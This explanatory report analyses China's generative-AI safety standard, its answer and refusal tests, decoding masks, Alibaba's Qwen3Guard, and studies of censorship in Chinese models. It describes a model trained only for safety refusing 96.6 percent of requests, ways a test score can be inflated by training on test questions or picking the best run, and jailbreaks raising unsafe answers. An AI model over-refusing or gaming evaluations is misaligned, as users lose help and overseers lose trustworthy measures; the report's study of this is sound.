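Huawei described its version of the DeepSeek model as "nearly 100 percent successful" in preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics, according to *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend chips to train it, and DeepSeek had no apparent part in the work. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) gives a success rate of nearly 100 percent against 14 common threats but only a little over 40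 percent against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training.

The gap between those two numbers suggests that a model can learn to handle plain questions almost perfectly and still be easy to trick. The standard also requires the model to answer many questions about politics, so preventing discussion of political topics does not quite meet it.

### The tests of answers and refusals

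The provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, covering every type of content and every language that the service offers. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in groups A.1 (socialist core values) and A.2 (discrimination), and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the remaining 870. The provider also needs written criteria for recognising each risk in an answer.

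Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2. The other contains questions that it should answer. The assessor draws random samples from all three banks:

| What the assessor measures | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers without any of the 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% |
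| Answers without any of the 31 risks, judged by keywords, classifiers or similar tools | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% |

The last row prevents a model from passing by refusing every question. A refusal contains no incitement, discrimination or trade secrets, so such a model would score about 100 percent in the first three rows, but it would fail the fourth. A model that answered everything would fail the third row. To pass all four, a model has to distinguish questions it should refuse from questions it should answer.

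The questions that the model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history, and heroes and martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Each subject needs at least 20 questions. A nervous developer would prefer the model to say nothing on these subjects, because a wrong answer could be a political offence. But a model that refuses whenever a question mentions the Communist Party or an ethnic minority would probably fail.

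This makes the standard more demanding than a ban on sensitive subjects. A student's question about a famine or a political purge isn't obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, so the model has to answer it without harming the national image. The safest answer is the official account. The rule against refusing too often therefore means the model answers more questions, but it also gives developers a reason to teach it approved answers.

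The test is less strict than the rule behind it. The provider writes the questions, and it can satisfy the requirement on history by asking about dynasties and inventions. The assessor counts only refusals, so a misleading answer passes. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a provider could count a polite change of subject as an answer, although DeepSeek counted irrelevant replies as refusals in its own tests.

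There is an exception for specialised models. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, can move history from the bank of questions the model should answer to the bank of questions it should refuse. This is sensible for a product with a narrow purpose, but it also lets a provider avoid difficult subjects by describing its model as specialised.

The refusal rule is also unclear about whether the refusals have to come from the model. Unlike the 90 percent rule, it doesn't use the term "model-generated content", so a provider could argue that a refusal from its filter counts. This argument is weak, because the rule is in the section on model output and the assessor tests "the model's refusal behavior".

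### Chance and averages

Because the assessor tests a sample, luck affects the result. If the bank is very large, a model's chance of passing one test with 1,000 questions depends on its true share of acceptable answers as follows:

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A model slightly below the mark therefore passes about one time in six. If the bank has exactly 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, so chance matters less, and a model that fails 11 percent of the bank passes about 9 percent of the time. The model also has to pass both human and machine judging. If the assessor draws a separate sample for each from a large bank, a model with a true rate of 89 percent passes both only about 3 percent of the time. If the same answers are used for both, the chance stays near 17 percent.

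The standard does not limit the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 89 percent has a better than even chance of passing a single test at least once in four tries, and a provider that runs its own assessment could report only the successful attempt.

Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services and has an affiliate among the standard's drafters, recommends a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, rather than the standard's 95, because provincial regulators often demand more than the standard does. Chance may be another reason for the advice, since a careful provider would want the margin even if regulators required only 95 percent. On a test of 300 questions, a model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95 percent would fail more than 40 percent of the time, while one at 97 percent would fail about 2 percent of the time.

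Errors in grading are probably a bigger problem than luck. DeepSeek found that GPT-4o's labels agreed with people's in more than 95 percent of the sampled cases. That is good agreement, but small errors can still change the result because the pass mark allows only 10 percent bad answers. If a grader mislabels 4 percent of all answers, always in the model's favour, a model with 14 percent bad answers passes. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, but a company's own graders may well be lenient about a risk as vague as harming the national image.

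The pass mark also applies to the average across all the risks. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, failing all of them lowers the score by only 2.5 percentage points. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question about terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, answer everything else perfectly, score 92.5 percent and almost always pass. For a risk with 20 questions, such as breach of privacy, failing all of them lowers the score by one point.

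The refusal test makes this harder for the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2, because its question bank is smaller and its pass mark is higher. If a risk has 20 of the 500 questions, failing all 20 lowers the score by four percentage points. A model that failed every question on one such risk and handled the rest perfectly would still pass about 95 percent of the time, but it would fail if it did the same on two. The refusal test doesn't cover the other 14 risks, which include copyright, privacy and harm to health.

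A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but the samples are too small to support one. If a tester draws 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000, a risk with 20 questions in the bank will have about 10 in the sample. A model that answers a fifth of such questions badly would still answer all 10 acceptably about 11 percent of the time. More languages make the problem worse, because the minimum of 2,000 applies to the whole bank. The bank for a service in 50 languages could average 40 questions per language, or fewer than two per risk.

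Finally, the score applies only to the kind of question in the bank. Bit Wise invents a conversation in which a model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but then describes them when the user asks for examples of false foreign reporting. According to Bit Wise, such a simple trick does not work on commercial Chinese chatbots, and many close the chat after a refusal. However, closing the chat is a feature of the service rather than the model. When DeepSeek tested R1 without its filter, adding jailbreak instructions to the questions raised the share of unsafe answers from 25 to 86 percent. Providers must monitor user input for attacks, but the 90 percent test doesn't have to include any.

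### Training on the test questions

A company can raise its model's score without making the model much safer by training it on the test questions. The Chinese text, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), has different names for the question banks used in training and in the output test. But it does not require providers to keep the two separate, so the same question may appear in both.

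A company could reach an expected score of 90 percent by training on only part of the bank. If a model gives acceptable answers to 85 percent of new questions and has memorised good answers to a share *t* of the bank, its expected score is *t* + 0.85(1 − *t*). This equals 90 percent when *t* is one third, or about 667 of 2,000 questions. If the model gives acceptable answers to only 80 percent of new questions, it needs to have memorised half the bank.

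Some overlap between safety training and the test is legitimate. Both are supposed to cover the 31 risks, so a well-trained model's training data will include many questions that resemble those in the bank. A model that has learned to decline requests for pirated software should also decline requests for pirated films. The score is misleading if the model can handle only the exact wording it was trained on. To detect this, a tester would have to compare the model's results on the bank with its results on new questions, which the standard doesn't require.

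A provider can also fit its model to the bank without training on its questions. If it tests 20 versions of a model on the same questions and releases the one with the best score, some of that version's advantage will be luck.

The provider must update all three banks at least once a month, which offers some protection because a model trained in March cannot have memorised a question written in April. But the standard doesn't specify how many questions must change. Replacing 50 out of 2,000 would leave 97.5 percent of the bank unchanged. The provider also knows the new questions before its assessor does. Monthly updates are more useful for keeping up with events and with changes in what the censors forbid.

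Tests by the authorities are a stronger safeguard. Bit Wise reports that officials get access to the model before launch and ask it their own questions, so meeting the standard is necessary for approval but not sufficient. Developers also have to submit their question banks, annotation rules and keyword lists, so officials can check whether the developer's questions are too easy and avoid repeating them. A model that has only memorised the developer's questions would probably do much worse on the officials' questions.

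How well this works depends on how many questions the officials ask, how often they replace them and whether they test the raw model or the finished service. The authorities do not publish these details. If officials reuse questions, providers that have been through the process could pass them on, and compliance firms would have a commercial reason to collect them.

The regulators' tests matter more because almost no developer had hired an outside evaluator when Bit Wise was writing in 2024. The company that trained the model also wrote the questions, graded the answers and reported the score. The company could easily improve the test by keeping some questions away from the people who train the model. Machine-learning researchers routinely do this with their test data, but the standard does not require it.

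## Filters and constraints while the model writes

Section 5 of GB/T 45654-2025 does not name any decoding technique or model architecture. To comply with the standard, a provider may limit the words its model can choose, check every token with a second program, or do neither, as long as the model passes its tests.

Two other documents might have gone further, but neither is binding. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a chapter on technical countermeasures. In CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can hold companies to the framework even though it is not mandatory. The model AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has an article on AI that runs on users' own devices. According to AI Safety in China, this article would require more transparency and security, with an emphasis on privacy.

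### From scores to words

At each step of an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model then turns the scores into text:

1. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. It may discard unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the likeliest ones that together reach 95 percent.
3. It draws one of the remaining tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and adds it to the text.
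4. It gives the longer text back to the model, which computes new scores.

In the first step, a token with the score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). The operator sets the number *T*, called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores give 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, so the model picks the most likely token more often. At higher temperatures, the probabilities move closer together and the answers vary more.

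The standard sets no temperature for the 90 percent test of the model's answers, so a provider could test its model at a low temperature and run the service at a higher one. Answers also vary by chance. A model that answers a certain question badly one time in ten will probably pass on that question in the test, but a user who asks it seven times has slightly more than a 50 percent chance of getting a bad answer.

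### Masking forbidden tokens

The simplest constraint on decoding is a mask. Before the software computes the probabilities, it sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability zero. The other probabilities grow in proportion. If the software masks the first of the three tokens above, the remaining two had a total probability of 0.5 before masking, so their probabilities become 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

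Unlike training, a mask guarantees that a token never appears. But the model must then use its next choice, which may be worse. If the mask blocks "Paris", the model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". A crude mask therefore adds errors to the model's answers, which the standard separately requires providers to reduce.

A list of forbidden words also cannot filter text by its meaning. "Take these tablets with alcohol" is dangerous advice, but all its words are harmless and also appear in "Do not take these tablets with alcohol", so no list can block the first sentence and allow the second. Many of the 31 risks, including discrimination, false information and damage to someone's reputation, likewise depend on what a sentence claims, and the same claim can be worded in many ways.

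A mask also acts late, because it has no effect until the forbidden term is about to appear. Suppose a model starts its answer with opening A or opening B, each half of the time. After A, a forbidden term follows in 90 percent of cases, and after B it never does. If the provider generated many answers and threw away those with the forbidden term, only about 9 percent of the remaining answers would start with A (0.05 out of 0.55). With a mask, half of all answers still start with A. In most of those, the sentence was leading up to the forbidden term and the model has to finish it another way, which can produce odd or false statements.

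### Matching terms in Chinese text

Most forbidden terms consist of several tokens. The software cannot just mask the first token of such a term, because many harmless words may start with the same token. For a three-token term, it has to track the text so far and mask the third token only when the first two have just appeared. Because the same characters can often be split into tokens in different ways, the software also has to compare characters instead of token numbers. It can do this quickly even for the 10,000 terms of a keyword library.

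Matching is harder in Chinese. A token may contain a whole phrase, one character or part of a rare character. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and many language models split rare characters into those bytes. Until the model has written all the bytes of such a character, the software has only a fragment that does not match anything on the list.

Chinese writing also has no spaces between words, so a listed term can appear by accident where two other words meet. For example, 发展中国家 ("developing countries") combines 发展中 ("developing") and 国家 ("country"), but its third and fourth characters form 中国 ("China"). A rule that blocked the string 中国 would therefore also block the phrase "developing countries".

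Word boundaries are harder to identify during generation than in a finished text, where software can usually work them out, because the filter has to act before the rest of the sentence exists. When the model is about to write 国 after 中, for example, the software cannot determine whether 家 will follow. It can block the character, which sometimes ruins a harmless phrase, or let the model write a little further and remove the text later if necessary. With the second option, users may see the term before it disappears unless the service holds back the last few characters instead of showing each token immediately.

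### Reweighting with a second model

A provider can make a token less likely instead of forbidding it. For each candidate token, a second model estimates the probability *s* that the finished answer will be acceptable if that token comes next. The software multiplies each token's original probability by its *s*, then scales the results so they add up to 1. Researchers developed several versions of this method around 2020 and 2021, partly to make the models of that time less abusive.

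For the three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the second model's estimates are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.47, gives new probabilities of about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.38. The first token can still appear, but much less often.

If the estimates are accurate, reweighting solves the problem of the late mask. In the example with two openings, an answer that starts with A has a 10 percent chance of avoiding the forbidden term, and one that starts with B always avoids it. Reweighting therefore reduces the probability of opening A from 50 to 9 percent, the same share A would have if the provider discarded answers containing the term after they were written. Because reweighting steers the model away from the term at the start of the answer, the model does not have to change course in the middle of a sentence.

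In practice, the estimates are the weak point, because the second model has to predict how an answer will turn out from its first few words. Doing this for several candidates at every step takes more time and computation than applying a mask. Reweighting also can't guarantee that a token never appears, since even an unlikely one will occasionally be chosen over millions of conversations.

### Qwen3Guard

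Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifies text without changing the model's probabilities. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, each in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The generative version evaluates a complete question or answer, while the streaming version evaluates an answer token by token as the model writes it. Anyone can download and use both.

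The streaming version is a separate model that runs beside the chatbot. It consists of a Qwen3 language model with extra output layers, called classification heads. A conversation goes like this:

1. The user's question goes to the chatbot and the guard at the same time. The guard labels the question, and the provider's software decides whether to continue.
2. As the chatbot writes, the software forwards each new token to the guard.
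3. One classification head computes probabilities for the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Another computes probabilities for categories such as violence, self-harm and copyright.
4. If two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe, the guard flags the answer.

The guard does not change the chatbot's parameters, so in principle a provider can use it with any model. But another company's chatbot may divide text into different tokens, which the software would presumably have to convert first.

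To train the streaming version, Alibaba needed to know at which token each bad answer became bad. People often disagree about this, so Zhao and colleagues automated the labelling. They cut each bad answer off after every token and had several language models continue it from there. If at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a large model then judged whether the unfinished text was itself bad. This second check was necessary because models sometimes continue a harmless beginning with bad content. The first token to meet both conditions marked the start of the bad content.

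The categories only partly match the 31 risks. Alibaba defines its political category as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The standard also covers incitement to subvert state power, separatism and harm to the national image, none of which has to involve a false statement. Qwen3Guard has no category for trade secrets or unfair competition. A provider could fill these gaps by training the guard further on its own examples. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection* shows customers how to deploy and fine-tune the smallest generative model.

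### Accuracy and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad answers that the guard flags. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a high score requires both. The versions with 4 billion parameters scored as follows on the classification of answers:

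| Test | Generative version | Streaming version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, average | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| Chinese, average | 87.3 | 84.9 |
| Many languages, average | 78.1 | 75.5 |
| Chinese political topics, "controversial" counts as unsafe | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| Chinese political topics, "controversial" counts as safe | 84.1 | 68.5 |

Classifying an unfinished answer lowers the score by only about two points on average. The average scores are somewhat inflated, because they include only the better result for each test from the different ways of treating "controversial". A provider has to choose a treatment before it knows the right answers, and on political topics the wrong choice lowers the streaming version's score by 21 points.

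Guard models from Meta, Google and Nvidia scored between 17.5 and 28 on the answers in Alibaba's own political test. They mostly failed to recognise what Alibaba considers politically harmful, so a Chinese provider could not simply use a foreign guard model.

The F1 score does not show how often the guard flags harmless answers, and Zhao and colleagues do not report that rate separately. The political test allows a rough estimate because exactly half of its 4,038 answers are harmful. If the streaming version misses harmful answers as often as it flags harmless ones, its score of 89.7 means that both error rates are about 10 percent.

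Harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use. If 100 out of 10,000 answers were harmful, the guard, with the same error rates, would catch 90 of them but also flag about 1,020 harmless answers, so more than nine out of ten flags would be false. The real share of false flags is probably lower, because most questions to a chatbot are about recipes or homework, which are easier to classify than politics. But a guard that blocked 10 percent of harmless political answers could push the finished service over the standard's 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals.

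Long answers give a streaming guard more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, a 1,000-token answer has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm. This explains why Qwen3Guard waits for two suspicious tokens in a row. The rule removes isolated errors but helps less when the guard misclassifies a whole sentence, because the errors then fall on neighbouring tokens. Zhao and colleagues warn that false alarms and misses may be more common for ambiguous phrases early in an answer and for languages with little training data.

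*NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that needs no training and no token-level labels, which would remove the most laborious part of Alibaba's method. The paper compares Qwen3Guard with two other systems from 2025, Kelp and SCM. Kelp detects risks token by token and can interrupt an answer. SCM usually runs a small classifier on the hidden states, the internal numbers that a language model computes at each step.

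### Stopping, withdrawing and rewriting an answer

When a guard flags an answer, the provider's software can stop the chatbot and leave the unfinished answer on the screen, or delete the text and show a standard message instead. The user may already have read the deleted text, and if the service sends its answers to another company's program, the provider cannot take them back.

The longer the guard takes to flag unsafe text, the more of it the user sees. Zhao and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag was in that sentence in 86 percent of them. The guard would probably do worse on real answers, because the test left out those on which the annotators disagreed. In another 569 cases, the text included the chatbot's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The guard detected the problem within 128 tokens in 66.8 percent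 of these. At 50 tokens per second, 128 tokens take about two and a half seconds to appear.

A provider could use the generative version in the same way by giving it the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens, but this would be wasteful. For a 1,024-token answer, the guard would process 16,896 tokens, about 16 times as many as the streaming version, which processes each token once. The gap grows with the length of the answer.

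The software can also go back and let the chatbot try again instead of ending the conversation. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a method called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens in a buffer. When the guard detects a problem, the software removes the bad passage, prompts the chatbot to reflect on the problem and has it continue from the earlier point, with up to five attempts.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, and prompts that mostly try to provoke harmful answers. With the model's reasoning turned off, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent according to one grading model and from 64.7 to 95.7 percent according to another. Answer quality also improved, but users had to wait an average of 70 extra tokens. With reasoning turned on, the wait was 101 tokens and safety improved less.

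The two grading models' scores for the same chatbot differ by 10 percentage points, enough to put it above or below a 90 percent mark. The results show that a guard can raise a chatbot's score by more than 30 points without any change to its parameters. The prompts were more hostile than the standard requires, so the chatbot might score differently in a Chinese assessment.

### Duties while the service is running

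The standard does require some checks while people are using a service, mostly on what they type:

| Section | What the provider must do | What the assessor checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 | Monitor input for attacks, test the model regularly and have emergency measures | Written procedures, logs and records |
| 6.5 | Detect illegal and unhealthy input, suspend users who repeatedly enter it and employ monitoring staff | Technical documents, published rules and staff records, with interviews |
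| 6.7 | Review what the model generates on phones and other devices, keep logs and update the keyword lists | Whether the security module exists and has these functions |

Sections 5.3 and 6.5 both require providers to monitor input. Section 5.3 covers attacks on the model, such as attempts to steal data or insert hidden instructions, while section 6.5 covers users who ask for forbidden content. A provider can choose how many violations lead to a suspension, but it must announce the number. It also needs enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and their work includes following national policy and analysing complaints.

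Input filters can make the same mistakes as filters for training data. A history student who keeps asking about a terrorist group may set off a keyword filter every time and lose access to the service. The 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals offers little protection against this, because it applies to the model and not expressly to the filter in front of it. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba reports that it reduced false positives in Prompt Guard, Meta's tool for screening input.

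The standard does not expressly require online services to screen each answer before the user sees it. Only section 6.7, on devices, requires such a review. Online providers still have good reason to screen answers, because the Interim Measures oblige them to stop illegal content they discover. When Alibaba has no pre-approved answer to a question, it screens both the question and the model's output.

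The rule for devices sets no minimum size for the keyword list. The provider must update the list regularly when the device is online, so a phone that stays offline keeps its old list. The module must also be able to upload its logs or let someone export them. A classifier would handle meaning better than a keyword list, but it would use more memory and battery. The smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and averaged 81.9 on Chinese answers, three points below the 4-billion-parameter version.

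For these checks, the assessor only has to confirm that an input filter or a device's security module exists and has the right functions. None of the checks measures how well a filter works. In CCTV News's *Key Points of the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says that regular professional testing of guardrails is still lacking.

### Whether masked text is raw output

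The 90 percent test covers only content "directly output by the model", and it is unclear whether this includes text that a model writes under a mask. Nobody edits such text afterwards, but without the mask the model might have written something else.

There is a good technical argument for counting masked text as raw output. A model produces only scores, and software must choose tokens to turn them into text. If any processing of the scores disqualified the text, there would be nothing to test. Many services also discard unlikely tokens to improve their answers. This sets the tokens' probabilities to zero, just as a mask does, so it would be strange to accept one operation and reject the other.

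The argument against counting a mask as part of the model is based on the rule's purpose. The definition separates the model's own behaviour from the filters around it, and applying a keyword list earlier does not make it part of the model. Both methods that section 5.1 suggests for making answers safer change the model itself, whereas a provider can delete a mask in seconds without changing the parameters.

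The second argument is stronger. Ordinary decoding settings apply to every subject, while a safety mask exists to keep particular content out of the answer. An assessor could use this difference as a test and switch off any component whose job is to detect or block risky content. But neither the definition nor the test procedure mentions decoding, so a provider that tests with its mask on can defend its choice. The two interpretations would treat the main techniques roughly like this:

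| Technique | If decoding constraints are part of the model | If safety components must be off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary temperature and sampling settings | Raw output | Raw output |
| Mask on forbidden terms | Raw output | Not raw output |
| Reweighting with a second model | Raw output | Not raw output |
| Going back and trying again | Debatable | Not raw output |
| Standard message instead of the answer | Not raw output | Not raw output |

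The interpretation matters a great deal when software generates new answers until a guard accepts one. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are bad, and the guard catches 90 percent of the bad ones with no false alarms. Of every 100 answers, the guard would accept 70 good ones and 3 bad ones, so about 4 percent of the accepted answers would be bad. The model alone would fail the test by a wide margin, but the model and guard together would pass easily, and the model would still have written every word of the accepted answers.

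If masked text counts, testing is simple because the assessor can use the same settings as the product. But the result then depends on the current list of forbidden terms, so a provider that updates the list every week also changes the system being tested every week, even if the model's parameters stay the same. If masked text does not count, the assessor needs access to the model without its safety components and has to know which settings the provider used. It would be best to run the test both ways at a stated temperature. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the model's safety comes from the constraints.

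### Open weights and control over decoding

Whether masked text counts as raw output matters more for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls the decoding. The developer can publish a list of forbidden terms and recommended settings with the weights, but users can ignore both. If masked text counts, a company could pass the test with a mask, file its service and then publish the weights of a model whose unmasked answers no assessor has tested. If it does not, the test at least covers the unmasked model that users download, although they can still choose a different temperature from the one in the test.

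TC260 recognises in its framework that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every downloaded copy. It also criticises closed models because their rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. A mask has both weaknesses, since users can remove it from an open model and outsiders cannot see it in a closed one.

In Huaqiao's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), a longer version of the CCTV interview, the interviewer says the framework also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Such guidance may influence companies that offer a public service, but the authorities are unlikely to notice what someone does with a model on a private computer.

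A developer that wants its restrictions to still apply after someone downloads the model has to build them into the parameters. Zhao and colleagues also tried this with Qwen3-4B, using Qwen3Guard's labels as rewards in training. When they rewarded only safety, the model refused 96.6 percent of all requests. They then added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals. Without reasoning, the resulting model gave safe answers in 86.5 or 98.1 percent of cases, depending on the grading model, slightly more than with the guard at run time. With reasoning, the difference was larger. The trained model gave safe answers in 83.4 or 97.4 percent of cases, compared with 72.0 or 88.9 percent with the guard at run time.

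Training has drawbacks that a guard avoids. With reasoning on, the trained model's score on a difficult science test fell from 55.9 to 51.2, and a provider that wants to change its policy has to train the model again. With reasoning off, the trained model refused only 5.3 percent of requests, although most were harmful, because it had learned to give a safe response instead. That may be better for users, but the Chinese standard also tests refusals. A model trained this way could fail that test even if it passes the test of its answers, unless the assessor counts a safe change of subject as a refusal.

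## What tests of Chinese models show

Outsiders cannot see a company's keyword lists or training data, but they can question its models. A restriction can be built into the training data, the fine-tuning, the decoding or the filters around the service, and the resulting refusal looks much the same to the user in each case. Researchers therefore put the same questions to several versions of a model and compare the answers.

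### One model in several places

The basic test design requires a model with open weights. Researchers question the model through the company's own service, then question a copy that runs without the company's filters, either on their own computers or with an independent host. They also ask questions in different languages and include non-Chinese models for comparison.

| Difference | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
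| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's service refuses and the copy answers | A restriction in the service | Whether a filter, hidden instructions or decoding settings cause it |
| Both refuse | A restriction in the weights | Whether it comes from pre-training or fine-tuning |
| The fine-tuned model avoids a subject and the pre-trained one does not | An effect of fine-tuning | Whether the developer intended it |
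| The model refuses more in Chinese than in English | An effect tied to language | Whether the cause is the training text or deliberate training |
| Chinese models refuse more than others | A difference by origin | Why it exists |

Decoding is the hardest of the four to detect. The copy lacks both the company's filters and its mask on forbidden words, so comparing the copy with the company's service can't separate their effects. An error message from the service points to a filter, but a fluent, evasive answer could come from the weights, hidden instructions or a mask. None of the main studies isolates decoding.

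The most direct comparison is by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, showed models 160 images on 12 sensitive topics and asked for a description with the likely context. They did this in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), and tested two of the models with two hosts each:

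| Model | Host | Sensitive images that got an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 VL | Alibaba's international service | Under 30% |
| Qwen3 VL | US host | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese, 65% in Traditional Chinese |
| GLM 4.5V | Z.AI, the developer's service | None on Party leaders or Uyghur protests, under 30% on five other topics |
| GLM 4.5V | US host | Nearly all |

GLM's refusals therefore came almost entirely from the service, while Qwen's came from both the service and the model. In English, nearly all of Qwen's refusals disappeared when the model ran on a US host, but in Traditional Chinese the US-hosted copy still refused 35 percent of the images. Those refusals were almost always written answers rather than error messages, which fits a restriction in the weights.

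The experiment has two weaknesses. Ryan and colleagues told each model its name and developer before every question, which may have made it more careful. They also tested only international services, because services inside China require a Chinese phone number or a company account. The versions that providers file with the CAC may be stricter.

Tests of 2026 models also find filters in the service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own interface rejected 20 finance questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". The model answered all 20 when the same requests reached Moonshot through another company's interface.

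*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark on information operations, tested 19 models with requests about 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, complied with these requests 64 percentage points less often than with benign political ones. Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer. Even if all 55 counted as failures, they would explain at most 27.5 of the 64 points, so much of the drop must have another cause, such as the model's training or hidden instructions. Ten of the 19 models showed drops of less than 10 points.

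Most researchers test the models through a programming interface, which misses some of what ordinary users experience. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, also tried some chatbots by hand and found restrictions on whole conversations and accounts. For instance, Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the conversation. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots as consumer products, with the accounts set to New York and the language to Simplified Chinese. All three followed the government's official narratives and censored answers in real time.

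### Restrictions in the weights

A restriction that remains after a model is downloaded must be in its weights, and DeepSeek-R1 was an early example. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that R1 still avoided Chinese political topics when people ran it privately. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. Because the collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, it cannot show how often R1 censors prompts.

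Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored answers were explicit refusals, so a program that looks for censorship by counting apologies would have missed almost all of the rest. The other 97.3 percent were stock statements praising China or its government's position, without the reasoning that R1 normally writes first.

Naseh and colleagues also show why the comparison with other models matters. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was poorly suited to their purpose because OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them too. Many asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. Without comparing against the American model, a researcher could have mistaken ordinary safety training for political censorship.

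Researchers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning to find out whether a restriction comes from pre-training or fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and found that sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group. The same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 put these topics below the average for harmless ones, so fine-tuning does not normally have this effect. The paper concludes that the sensitivity probably entered Qwen during fine-tuning, but not that Alibaba put it there deliberately. Fine-tuning changes many things at once, and the sensitivity could be a side effect.

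*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found that both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model have an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions. This is further evidence that some restrictions are in the models' weights.

### Refusals and wrong answers

A model can withhold information by refusing, leaving something out, giving a false answer or presenting the government's view as fact. Refusals are the easiest to count. Pan and Xu searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short answers, and the results matched human judgement more than 90 percent of the time.

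Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. They wrote the questions in June 2023, basing most of them on events, people and web pages that the Chinese government is known to have censored. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

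The models rank differently on accuracy than on refusals. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 8 percent of Baichuan's and 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models in this comparison. Baichuan was no less accurate than the American models by this measure, but it also refused most often, and a model can't give a wrong answer to a question it refuses.

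An inaccurate answer is weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A developer is unlikely to have trained the model to give this answer. More likely, the training data contained little about Liu and the model generated a false one. Censorship may still be the underlying cause, because it removed information about Liu from the Chinese internet long before developers trained models on that material.

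### Omissions

To detect an omission, a researcher needs to know what the answer could have contained, and the written reasoning of some models can show this. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used DeepSeek's own interface to ask DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025).

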